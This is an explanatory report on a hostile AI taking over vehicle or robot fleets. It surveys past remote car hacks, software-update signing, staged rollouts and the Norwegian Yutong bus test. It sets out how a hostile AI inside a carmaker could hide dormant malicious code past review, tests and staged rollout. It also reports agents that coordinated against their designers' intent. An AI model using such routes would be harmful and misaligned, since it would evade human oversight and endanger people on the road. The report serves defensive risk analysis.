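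Language models still drive badly. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026), three researchers let language models drive a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches, probably because the model had to work out each move before making it. GPT-6 did best, but Walford ranks it well below Waymo. A car driven like this could hurt somebody standing close by, but most people could avoid it by walking away.

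Car makers are more likely to give language models only part of the job. Some already use them in voice assistants for drivers. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes a design with two AI agents, one that learns what the passenger wants and one that suggests manoeuvres such as a lane change. Neither can operate the brakes or the steering. A separate, non-AI program checks each suggestion against fixed rules on safe distances, acceleration and traffic law before passing it on. A hostile agent in such a car could pick a bad route, but the rules should block an order to hit someone.

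This protection is only a proposal, and Eslami and Yu report no road test of it. They designed it mainly to stop outsiders from manipulating a well-behaved agent, for example by corrupting its memory, so a hostile agent is a harder case. They also point out that one malicious update can reach an entire fleet. Because the rule-checker is itself software, such an update could presumably replace it too.

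To attack together, thousands of copies of a driving model would also have to coordinate. The behavior of the July agents suggests that it isn't safe to assume copies will stay separate. OpenAI had meant many of those agents to work alone, but they found ways to exchange messages and began to divide up the work, though not very well, and they sometimes got in each other's way. Cars in one fleet could coordinate more easily if the operator's backend already passed information between them.

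### The nearest real case

No AI system appears to have taken over vehicles or robots on its own initiative outside a laboratory, although a small or failed attempt might never have become public. The closest known case involved a man with a games controller and robot vacuum cleaners.

Early in 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine operated. When his app connected to DJI's servers, they gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. According to TechSpot, he could command them as if they were his own. He reported the flaw. DJI says it had already found the flaw in an internal review in late January, and that it affected the Romo and some power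 stations (DroneDJ, 2026).

A person gave the orders throughout, and the AI only helped with the programming. But the case meets the first two conditions for a fleet attack, since one server flaw let a stranger both reach the robot vacuums and control their motion. It did no harm because the vacuums are small and slow. Azdoufal was not looking for a flaw, and he needed only enough skill to ask a coding assistant for a remote control.

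### Defenders use the same tools

Car makers can have AI search their software for flaws before an attacker does. They also have advantages an outside attacker lacks, such as the source code and as many test cars as they want.

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, tested how well language models help find flaws in control-unit software, using nine pieces of software in which they had planted 47 flaws. Conventional analysis found 34% of them. Adding language models raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on the clean code included for comparison. That still leaves about 14 flaws undetected, and an attacker may need only one or two. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Outside the car industry, CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that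 it has built its own AI system for testing networks. It argues that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt such tools faster.

Finding a flaw helps only if the maker fixes it, and makers vary widely in how quickly they do. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat* reports that Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending out a fix for flaws that let researchers near a car listen to its occupants and operate its wipers. Two other makers took about two hours to fix a flaw that let researchers track, unlock and start cars remotely. The most likely reason is that a company can repair its own servers at once, while hundreds of thousands of cars each need new software. If so, the flaws that expose a whole fleet through the maker's servers are also the quickest to fix once reported.

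The same article cites a count of 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, up 30% from the first. The number of serious ones rose from 75 to 161. Car software may be getting worse, or more people may be looking for flaws with better tools. Murray expects attacks to increase steeply and defences to improve, and he thinks the result will be "a net positive".

His optimism is reasonable for attacks from outside, at least for makers that can patch in hours, but not for attacks by a hostile agent inside the company. If the same model wrote the code and searches it for flaws, using it more does not make the fleet safer from that model. A maker could reduce the risk by having another developer's model review the code, and by leaving the decision to release an update to people who can refuse it.

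## What past remote hacks of cars achieved

Security researchers have remotely hacked cars and car makers' servers many times since 2015. Those who got into a maker's servers could usually locate, unlock and start any connected car of the brand, sometimes in several countries, but they could not drive it. Those who gained control of the brakes or steering demonstrated this on one car at a time. Nobody has publicly driven a whole fleet remotely, though the 2015 Jeep attack came closer than its single test car suggests.

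The table lists the cases with a known repair time, ordered from the least control over the car to the most. Repair times are measured from when the researchers reported the problem to the maker, except for the Jeep.

| Year | Maker | Cars exposed | Distance | Power gained | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Volkswagen (ID.4) | One at a time | Near the car | Listening to occupants, wipers | 18 months to begin |
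| 2019 | Mercedes-Benz | Over 2 million in China | Any | Doors, windows, lights, engine start | 22 days |
| 2024 | Subaru | All connected cars in the US, Canada and Japan | Any | Location, locks, engine start and stop | 16 hours |
| 2026 | Two unnamed brands | Every connected car on the affected servers | Any | Location, locks, engine start and stop | About 2 hours |
| 2017 | Tesla | The whole fleet | Any | Location, remote commands, a slow move over a few dozen feet | Hours, for the main flaw |
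| 2015 | Fiat Chrysler (Jeep) | About 1.4 million recalled | Miles in the test, possibly any | Engine, transmission, brakes, some steering | Recall three days after the news broke |

### Locating, unlocking and starting cars

In November 2024 two security researchers, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah, took over an employee's account on a website for Subaru's staff. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, they could then locate, lock, unlock, start and stop any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see where each car had been over the past year, to within five metres. The records for a 2023 Impreza that Curry had bought for his mother contained about 1,600 positions. To check for hidden safeguards, the two asked a friend for her number plate and unlocked her car, and she received no notification.

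Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the report, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously. The fix stopped outsiders from taking over staff accounts, but Subaru had designed the system to give its own employees these powers. Curry thinks such systems are very hard to secure while so many people have such broad access. An AI agent in a customer-support job might have the same access without breaking in.

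On 7 November 2026, the same two researchers published flaws that gave similar powers. *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes how they could get into any customer account on the login servers of two unnamed carmakers. If the customer had a connected car, they could do whatever the owner's app could do: see the car's location and data, lock and unlock the doors, and start or stop the engine. They tested the whole attack only on American accounts and cars. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the researchers could also stop the app's notifications from reaching the owner's phone, so an owner might not have noticed an intruder.

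The affected servers also had customers outside the United States. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes a separate attack on Australian systems that began with only a car's number plate. An employee tool let the researchers add features to a car's service but not send the car commands. They spent two more weeks on the login system to be able to do so. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the carmaker fixed this flaw within hours too. It also says a single company is behind both brands, although Shah and Curry call them two automakers. If iTnews is right, counting cars by brand would understate how many cars an intruder at that company could reach.

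In owners' apps, the command to stop the engine normally just ends a remote start. Neither the Subaru write-up nor the 2026 ones describe stopping a car that somebody was driving.

Flaws of this kind are common. Shah and Curry list ten brands, including Honda, Ford, Porsche and Subaru, whose cars they had already found ways to control remotely. Some of the flaws were in services that several brands shared. The Record's *Researchers find bugs allowing access, remote control of cars* reports that in 2022 Curry's team needed only a car's identification number to locate, unlock and start any connected Honda, Nissan, Infiniti or Acura through the connected-car service Sirius XM.

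Older cars are exposed too. In 2025 a researcher named Zveare gained access to another unnamed carmaker's cars and could track, unlock and start them. SecurityWeek reports that he needed only the owner's name, and that he thought the method would work on any of the carmaker's models made since 2012 with a standard telematics module.

Other attacks, like those using the Volkswagen flaws, require a device near the car. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* examined six add-on systems that dealers or owners install to control a car from a phone, and found critical flaws in three. A malicious app on a phone within Bluetooth range could unlock, immobilise or start the car. The researchers estimate that more than two million vehicles are vulnerable, and each owner has to install the repair by hand. These flaws are harder to exploit in many cars at once than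 a flaw on a server, but they will probably remain in some cars for years.

### Reaching the brakes and the steering

The best-known case of hackers controlling a car's motion is still the Jeep. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive spent a year learning to break into connected cars, according to Fortune (2015). Their target was a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that nobody had modified beforehand, as Valasek and Miller (2015) emphasise in their title, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. Miller told Scientific American that the big difference from their earlier work was that this attack was remote.

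Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove the Jeep on a highway while the two researchers hacked it from miles away. They started with the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they then cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Security Affairs adds that they could also switch off the engine, apply the brakes and turn the steering wheel.

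Most of these powers depended on the car's speed. In Greenberg's account, the researchers could cut the transmission at highway speed, but they could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the wheel only in reverse. They did not demonstrate control of the accelerator. They could have killed someone by stranding a driver in fast traffic or disabling a slow car's brakes at a crossing, but they could not have aimed the Jeep at a person in front of it.

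The researchers could have reached many more cars than the one they tested. Security Affairs reports that they could search Sprint's mobile network for other cars with the same entertainment system and locate them. Greenberg wrote that the attacker's laptop could be on the other side of the country. eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) confirms that Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. However, the researchers had worked out the brake commands on a Cherokee, and other models might have required further work.

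Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab later hacked a Tesla Model S in a similar way. According to *Driving into the Unknown* (2025), a paper on the security of car entertainment systems, they got full rights over the Tesla's entertainment system and then controlled the car by sending messages on its internal network. They went on to study BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Lexus cars.

In 2025 the security company PCAutomotive reported that it could remotely turn the steering wheel of a Nissan Leaf, even while the car was moving. This is more dangerous than the control Miller and Valasek had over the Jeep's steering. But this too was a demonstration on a test car, and turning the wheel does not let an attacker see the road or control the speed.

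### The claim about six million Mercedes-Benz cars

*Driving into the Unknown* also claims that its own attack "enables remote control of approximately six million Mercedes-Benz vehicles". The paper lists the door locks, ignition, headlights and windows as controllable, but not the brakes or steering.

Six million is also too high for what the researchers showed. It is the number of connected Mercedes-Benz cars worldwide, according to public reports. The researchers tested the attack on six cars, with the owners' consent, and the server they had broken into held about two million accounts in their region. The paper notes that car makers often run separate servers in different regions, where the same flaws may take a different form. The evidence therefore supports a claim that an intruder could have unlocked and started about two million cars.

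The attack also appears to be several years old, since one of the flaws has an official identification number from 2019. In August of that year, the Chinese security company 360 Group reported what were probably the same flaws to Mercedes-Benz's parent, Daimler. The flaws it reported affected more than two million connected cars in China. 360 Group and Mercedes-Benz jointly presented them at the Black Hat security conference in 2020, and CarBuzz's *Mercedes-Benz E-Class Is Surprisingly Easy To Hack* reports that the researchers could not hack any of the car's safety functions.

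The case is still serious because the attack began with parts taken from one car and ended with commands to every car on the server. NHTSA's guidance warns against secrets in one vehicle that give access to others. 360 Group took 13 months from its first work on the cars to its report. Mercedes-Benz shut down the affected services two days after receiving the report and had fixed all the access flaws after 22 days. Shutting down a remote service blocks the intruder's commands at once, and owners lose the use of an app but can presumably still drive.

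### Where the flaws are

Published cases are a biased sample because researchers prefer to write about dramatic ones. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, collected flaws more systematically. Between January 2023 and April 2024, they held eight hacking contests in China. Each contest had six cars and lasted about 15 days. Contestants received a car and its app but no technical documents, and had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model that they had no legitimate access to. The team also accepted reports from researchers outside the contests.

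Of 890 reports, 649 described distinct flaws that could be exploited on real vehicles. The 48 cars in the contests came from 19 manufacturers. Manufacturers' cloud servers accounted for 37.8% of the flaws, phone apps for about 10%, and entertainment systems for 32%. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that researchers at a Swedish university similarly traced more than a third of connected-car software flaws to external apps, websites and cloud services.

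Wang and colleagues also classified the flaws by what an attacker could do with them. The most common result was loss of private data, which 84% of the flaws could cause. They judged that 247 flaws (38%) could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as control over critical functions such as steering or braking. Only ten flaws (1.5%) could lead to a driving accident.

The locations of the flaws closely fit the individual hacks. None of the 247 control-hijacking flaws was on a maker's servers. About 150 were in entertainment systems, 31 in phone apps, and the rest in control units, telematics units and networks. All ten of the flaws that could cause an accident were in control units. The server flaws put data at risk, and 176 of them could have let criminals lock systems or data and demand a ransom.

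This classification is rough because the researchers seem to have assigned the same dangers to every flaw of the same type in the same place. "Control hijacking" probably also includes much weaker powers than steering, since phone apps do not normally have a steering command. So the 38% is best read as an upper limit on the share of flaws that could affect driving.

Few of the flaws exposed large numbers of cars. Wang and colleagues rated only nine of the 649 flaws as critical, mostly because each affected a whole brand or model or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of the nine were on servers. Two-week contests favour flaws that are quick to find, such as the 75 weak passwords in the sample, so a patient attacker might find a larger share of serious ones.

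Researchers are still finding many new flaws in automotive systems. At a contest in January 2026, they demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in three days and won just over $1 million (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

### From one car to a fleet

The hacks so far give only limited support for the idea that an attacker could disable the brakes of two million cars by combining one team's ability to reach that many cars with another team's ability to disable a car's brakes. Taking over more Subaru accounts would have let an intruder unlock more cars but not drive any of them, whereas the researchers who reached the brakes got into the car's own computers.

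The Jeep hack is the best reason to take the combination seriously, because Miller and Valasek's route over the mobile network was open in many cars and, on the model they had studied, reached the brakes. An attacker with the same tools might have disabled many Cherokees before Sprint blocked the traffic. This would have caused crashes and blocked roads, but the limits on steering would have prevented the attacker from choosing the victims. A steering attack like the one on the Leaf would remove part of that limit if it worked on every car of a model.

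The 2017 hack of Tesla's servers is a different kind of exception. Hughes could move a car because Tesla had built a command for it, and the flaw he exploited gave him access to the whole fleet. Account breaches will become more dangerous if carmakers add more such commands. Robotaxi operators already send their cars destinations and suggested paths. None of the hacks described here involved a robotaxi operator, so these hacks are poor evidence of how well those companies protect their servers.

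An attacker who can command any car may also be unable to command all of them at once. In the account breaches, the researchers sent commands to individual cars, with the owners' permission. A maker's servers might block thousands of commands sent within a few minutes, or they might pass them all on. An accident with electric scooters suggests that some would pass them on. Curry recalls in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that he and his friends were trying out a scooter company's app at the University of Maryland when the horns and headlights of every scooter on campus turned on and stayed on for 15 minutes.

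Nobody has demonstrated an attack on a moving fleet, but that is weak evidence that one is impossible. Researchers who want to stay within the law test only cars that they own or have permission to use, and taking over thousands of cars in traffic would endanger the people inside. These concerns wouldn't stop a criminal group, but it can make money from stolen cars and data without crashing anything.

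The difference in effort between the Subaru and Jeep hacks is better evidence that remotely driving a whole fleet is hard. Curry and Shah reported the Subaru flaw the day after Shah found the staff website, while hacking the Jeep took two experts a year. An AI working ten times as fast would still need about five weeks for the Jeep work, as well as a car to practise on or a good substitute. This would be a real obstacle for an attacker in a hurry, but much less of one for an AI that can prepare unnoticed.

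The repair times in the table are also a poor guide to how long a hostile AI could keep access, because an attacker would not report the flaw. Mascellino points out that neither of the November 2026 write-ups says whether the researchers checked for earlier misuse.

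## Software updates, signing keys and staged rollout

An intruder would normally have to go through the update system to make a whole fleet do something its maker never built in. Code signing makes it very hard for an outsider to install a fake update, but it does little to stop a malicious version that the company builds and signs itself. A staged rollout catches most accidental faults early, but a well-hidden malicious version would probably still reach nearly every car.

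### From the developer's code to the car

Suppose a robotaxi operator wants its cars to brake more smoothly. An engineer or an AI agent changes a few hundred lines of code, and a colleague reviews the change before it enters the company's shared source code. To get a harmful change past this review, an attacker has to deceive the reviewer or take over both the author's and the reviewer's accounts. The attacker could also go through a supplier, whose code the operator's staff may never see. Cars increasingly run software from outside firms, and *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) notes that these firms stay in continuous contact with the carmaker to run updates and upgrade control units.

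A build server then turns the source code into the file the car will run. Whoever controls that server can make the file differ from the code the reviewer approved, and hardly anyone reads the file to check, because it consists of machine instructions. A company can guard against this by building the same source on two separate systems and comparing the results.

The software then goes through tests in simulation, on benches with real control units and on test cars. An attacker does not have to compromise any of these tests if the harmful code stays inactive while they run. The people who approve the release rely mostly on the test results, so they will approve a malicious version if it passed, or if it failed and someone falsified the report.

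After approval, a signing system combines the file with the company's secret key to produce the signature. An attacker has to steal the key or get the system to sign the wrong file.

The distribution servers send the signed file to the cars. They can tell a running car to download it immediately or wait until the car asks. According to the deployment guide for Uptane, a public standard for vehicle updates, the choice should make little practical difference. An intruder who controls only these servers cannot produce a valid signature, but could hold back a security fix or send out an old version with a known flaw. This is why updates carry version numbers and expiry dates.

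Before installing an update, the car verifies the signature with a public key that the maker stored in the car, and it rejects files that are older than its current software or have expired. An attacker without a valid signature would have to replace the stored key or find a flaw in the checking program. The car needs the correct time to tell whether a file has expired, and Uptane advises against taking it from satellite navigation because attackers can fake the civilian signal.

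Some designs take the car offline during installation and keep each control unit locked until the installer proves that it is authorised. If the new software doesn't start properly, the car can return to the previous version. This rollback works well when the fault is accidental, but malicious software that is already running might block it or falsely report that it has happened.

### Who can sign

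A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder then cannot copy the key and use it later. But the module signs whatever an authorised system sends it, so an intruder who controls that system can get malicious files signed without having the key.

Requiring several people to sign makes this harder. *Signing Keys*, part of the documentation for the update tool Repository Service for TUF, gives the example of an organisation whose five key holders all use their own keys in a joint ceremony to set up the system. These keys stay offline. Uptane's guide allows an offline key to be kept in a hardware module or on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, provided the update server cannot reach it.

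Uptane's guide suggests that a company with eight administrators should require at least five signatures for its most important file. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets five or more of the eight is about 0.04%. For suppliers, the guide suggests a minimum of one signature from two possible keys, so that losing one key does not stop the work. Under the same assumption, the chance that a thief gets at least one of those keys is 19%, compared with 10% for a single key. The guide does recommend more signatures where a supplier's key could affect more control units.

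The 0.04% figure holds only if the thefts are independent. An attacker who could reach all eight administrators in the same way would be much more likely to succeed. Requiring more signatures doesn't help if every signer relies on the same clean test report for a file that somebody altered earlier.

This happened to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system and added a backdoor to Orion. SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its real key and, from March 2020, sent it out as a normal update. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders then used this access against about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies.

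Customers' computers that checked the signature correctly found it valid, because the file did come from SolarWinds. The added code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, and nobody discovered it until December. A customer who had tested the update on a few machines for a month would almost certainly have gone on to install it everywhere.

The SolarWinds breach is strong evidence that a patient attacker can get past code signing, but only weak evidence that a similar attack would work on cars. The intruders wanted to read files unnoticed on ordinary computers. Someone who tampers with braking software has to make it work on particular hardware, and testing would probably expose a clumsy change.

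### Splitting trust between servers

Justin Cappos and Trishank Kuppusamy helped design Uptane on the assumption that attackers will eventually get in. *Deep Dive* (Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2018), a set of slides on a related system, lists earlier attacks through updates. The Flame malware misused Windows Update in 2012, an attack in South Korea in 2013 did more than $750 million of damage, and NotPetya infected multinational companies in 2017. Kuppusamy and Cappos conclude that a breach is a "question of when, not if", and that the design has to limit what the intruder can do afterwards.

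Uptane uses two servers. The image repository holds all the software a maker has released, and the people who run it sign its list of approved files with offline keys. The director runs automatically. It receives a report of what each car has installed, works out what that car needs next, and signs new instructions with keys that have to be online. A control unit that makes the full check accepts a file only if it appears in both the signed list and the signed instructions.

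| What the attacker controls | What a fully checking control unit would accept |
|---|---|
| The director and its online keys | Genuine software, but in combinations that may not work together |
| The image repository and a supplier's key | Nothing new, until the director selects the tampered file |
| All of these | Malicious software for that supplier's control units |
| Enough of the root keys on both servers | Any software, since root keys can replace all the others |

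The guide treats theft of the image repository's keys as much more serious than a breach of the director, presumably because a thief can leave a tampered file in the repository and wait for the maker's staff to release it.

Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for the full check, so Uptane lets them verify only the director's signature, and the split doesn't protect them. The guide acknowledges that someone with the director's key and a way to send messages on the car's internal network could install malicious software on these units. If the brakes rely on such a unit, their safety depends heavily on the security of that one online key.

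Recovery from a serious key theft is slow. The guide recommends that owners bring their cars to a dealership, because the maker cannot be sure whether a compromised control unit has installed a remote update or only faked it. A robotaxi operator could update its cars at its own depots. A maker with millions of privately owned cars would need months, and some of those cars would still be on the road with the attacker's software during that time.

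Carmakers choose how much of the Uptane design to follow, and its guide describes the recommendations as "advice, not gospel". Uptane addresses theft and intrusion, but not harmful updates that authorised staff or their AI agents prepare.

### What the proofs cover

Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that update systems are secure. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) examines UniSUF, a design that researchers at Chalmers University and Volvo Cars helped develop. UniSUF makes a separate encrypted package for each car so that nobody can reuse one car's package on another.

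The researchers modelled the design in ProVerif, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break a stated rule. It found none. In the model, an attacker cannot learn the secret keys, alter the software, make a car accept material from an earlier update, or make the steps happen out of order. The checks took about two seconds on a laptop. The researchers proved by hand that each step happens only once and that every update eventually ends.

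These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The root certificate, from which all the other keys get their authority, is trustworthy and already in the car.
- The cryptography is perfect.
- All the communication links are secure except one, the link that carries the software to the control unit.
- There is one supplier and one control unit per car, although real cars can have more than 100.
- None of the components is compromised.

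The last assumption excludes most of the attacks that matter here from the proof. The proof concerns an attacker who interferes with messages, but someone who controls the build server or works for the supplier does not need to interfere with them. ProVerif can show that the software came from the right supplier, but not whether it is safe to drive with. Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee the security of a real implementation.

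Searching Uptane for flaws has been at least as useful as proving it has none. Hagen and colleagues report that Lorch and others analysed it in 2024, allowing for stolen keys, and found all five known weaknesses and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. An earlier team led by Kirk tested a working version and showed that some attacks become possible when a developer leaves out a check, such as the one on expiry dates. A carmaker that uses Uptane could therefore still be vulnerable to an attack the standard was written to prevent.

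### A staged rollout in a fleet of 4,000

An operator with a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, about the size of Waymo's, could send an update to 40 cars first, then to 400, then to 2,000, and finally to all 4,000, waiting a day between stages. The operator would stop the rollout as soon as it noticed a problem.

First, assume the update has an accidental fault that shows up in one car in 50 each day. The chance that at least one of the first 40 cars shows it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If all 40 run normally, the operator moves on to 400 cars, where the fault is practically certain to appear. The expected number of cars reached is 40 × 0.55 + 400 × 0.45, or about 200.

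Now suppose somebody has hidden a malicious function in the update that stays inactive until a set date. The cars drive normally until then, so waiting and watching reveals nothing. Engineers can find the function only by examining the software, and we assume they have a 5% chance of finding it at each stage.

| Where the rollout stops | Cars reached | Accidental fault | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
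| First stage | 40 | 55% | 5% |
| Second stage | 400 | 45% | 4.8% |
| Third stage | 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Never | 4,000 | Practically 0% | 86% |
| Expected number of cars reached | | About 200 | About 3,540 |

The detection rates are invented, but the gap between the two results does not depend much on their exact values. Waiting two days after the first stage instead of one lowers the expected number for the accidental fault to about 110. Doubling the chance of discovering the malicious update in the first stage lowers its expected number only to about 3,360.

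Staging works because an accidental fault has many chances to appear while few cars have the update. An attacker, however, can choose when malicious code acts and will wait until the whole fleet has the update. An attacker who controls the director could also skip the stages altogether.

Some accidental faults are nearly as hard to catch. If a fault appears in only one car in 10,000 each day, perhaps because only an unusual road layout triggers it, the same rollout reaches about 3,500 cars on average. This may be partly why robotaxi operators sometimes have to recall a whole fleet's software.

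On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to customers' Windows computers worldwide without a staged rollout, and the machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many needed repair by hand because they could not start up to download a fix.

The fault was so obvious that even a very short trial would have caught it. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and waited an hour, the update would have disabled about 85,000 of them. The company let customers delay new versions of its main program. But the data file, which told the program what threats to look for, went out through a faster channel that customers couldn't delay. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages.

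Robotaxis also receive maps and settings, which a company may not think of as software. A faulty or malicious map or setting could change how the cars drive, so an operator that stages only its program updates could still send a dangerous change to the whole fleet at once.

### The Norwegian bus test

So far the attacker has had to break into the manufacturer's systems. A manufacturer that turned hostile, or that an AI or a government controlled, would already have access. In 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested what a Chinese bus manufacturer could do with that access.

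Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a test of two buses inside a mountain, isolated from the outside world. One was a new bus from Yutong, the world's largest bus maker by sales, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. According to Newsday, a photograph of the test was taken on 14 August 2025 in Sandvika, west of Oslo.

Unlike the Dutch bus, the Yutong bus could receive updates over the air. Its manufacturer also had access to the system that controls its battery and power supply, over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that Yutong had ever done so. The testers also found flaws in the platform that delivers the updates, which serves other companies too. The platform's provider has since fixed them.

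Yutong denies that it could interfere. It says it updates a bus only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not control of the vehicle (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). This may be Yutong's practice, but Ruter was describing what the connection makes possible, and an attacker who took over Yutong's servers would not have to follow the company's policy.

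Stopping a bus remotely gives an attacker much less power than driving it. The Norwegians said nobody could steer the buses remotely to cause a crash, according to the Finnish news report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* (MTV Uutiset). Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down remotely* reproduces a social-media post making a more alarming claim, that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses by overheating the batteries. Ruter's published findings do not mention any such danger.

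The larger worry is that many buses might stop at once in an emergency, when the Helsinki region plans to use them to evacuate people. About half of the region's buses are electric, and about half of those are Yutongs, so a command from one company could stop roughly a quarter of the fleet. Yutong sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

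Ruter's remedy was to control the maker's access to the bus. The Yutong model has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside, so Ruter can cut that connection, or hold back an update and inspect it first. Some Finnish operators have cut the connection completely, but they lose remote diagnostics, and the change may affect warranty repairs.

Arild Tjomsland, who helped with the test, is less confident about simple fixes. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that the test never demonstrated removing the SIM card. A bus can also receive signals through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a built-in electronic SIM could be hidden on a chip. They also say that the maker encrypts its updates, so the operator cannot freely examine them. Delaying an update may therefore not reveal what is in it, but it would still allow time for a fault to appear first in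 other operators' buses. The Norwegians planned further tests for autumn 2026.

Acting soon also mattered because Ruter's experts expected the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. They compared the buses' current functions to those of a car from 2016. Once a bus's software can steer and brake, the same update channel could reach those functions.

### The rules on vehicle software

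The main international rules are two United Nations regulations from 2020. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity from a vehicle's design until it is no longer in use, and to monitor for attacks. UN Regulation 156 requires them to have a system for managing software updates. They must protect updates against tampering, track which software each type of vehicle runs, and show that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state. Both regulations have applied to all new cars, buses and trucks in the European Union since July 2024. ISO 24089, an industry standard from 2023, describes in more detail how a company should plan and carry out updates.

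The United States applies neither regulation, and NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. Both regulations cover only road vehicles, so they do not apply to delivery drones or humanoid robots.

Both regulations mostly check whether a company has suitable procedures, and do not prescribe Uptane, five signatures or a particular series of stages. A review in Denmark shows how little such a check can reveal about a hostile maker. The accounting firm EY assessed bus manufacturers for Movia, Denmark's largest transport company, and Yutong's documents met 100% of the criteria for software updates. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others, but it relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Eleven days after Movia released the assessment, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that the company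 would tighten its security anyway.

Breivik and Tjomsland make a similar point about Norway, where the buses bought so far met every official requirement, but the authorities wrote those requirements when they took trust in the suppliers for granted. Eslami and Yu see a comparable gap for AI. The UN rules and the related security standard rely on components behaving predictably, and an AI agent that writes updates or drives the car does not fit that assumption.

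The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars instead excludes suppliers because of who controls them. It bans their software from model year 2027 and their hardware from model year 2030. It would not have covered Ruter's buses, which are too heavy. Norway's transport ministry has proposed guidance for buyers on suppliers' security ties, but no ban, and is taking comments until 19 November 2026.

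Excluding a supplier removes one party that could misuse the update channel, but the channel remains, under the control of whoever makes the car instead. An AI working inside an American or European carmaker could use it just as easily. Where Regulation 156 applies, a carmaker must have the vehicle's official approval extended before releasing an update that affects a system the approval covers, such as the brakes. But the carmaker itself assesses whether an update has such an effect, so an update with a well-hidden function could pass as one that needs no approval.

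## What software can make a vehicle do

In almost every new car, software controls how much power the motor delivers, and in many it can also brake and steer. A driver can usually overpower it, because the brake pedal and steering wheel are still physically connected to the wheels. Carmakers are gradually removing those connections, and some robotaxis have no pedals or steering wheel. Without them, people's protection is mostly other software, which a malicious update might also change.

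### Control of each function

Acceleration was the first function to become electronic in most cars. The accelerator pedal is now a set of sensors, which a control unit reads to set the power. A monitoring program compares the power with the level set by the pedal or the cruise control, and cuts it if the two don't match. If that fails, the driver can brake, since a car's brakes are normally much stronger than its engine. In 2009 the magazine Car and Driver held a Toyota Camry's throttle fully open at 70 miles an hour, and the brakes stopped the car in 190 feet, 16 feet more than usual.

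In most cars, the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels and works without electricity. Software can add braking with an electric pump, which is how stability control corrects a skid. It can also release a brake for a fraction of a second to keep a wheel from locking. The valves that do this sit between the pedal and the wheels, so a physical pedal doesn't fully guarantee that the driver can brake. The Jeep in the 2015 demonstration had a physical pedal, but its brakes still failed at low speed.

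In many hybrid and electric cars, pressing the brake pedal normally sends only an electronic request, so that software can divide the braking between the motor and the friction brakes. If the electronics lose power, a fluid path opens and the driver can work the brakes directly by pressing harder. Engineers designed that fallback for breakdowns, so the path may not open if the brake software is running normally but under an attacker's control.

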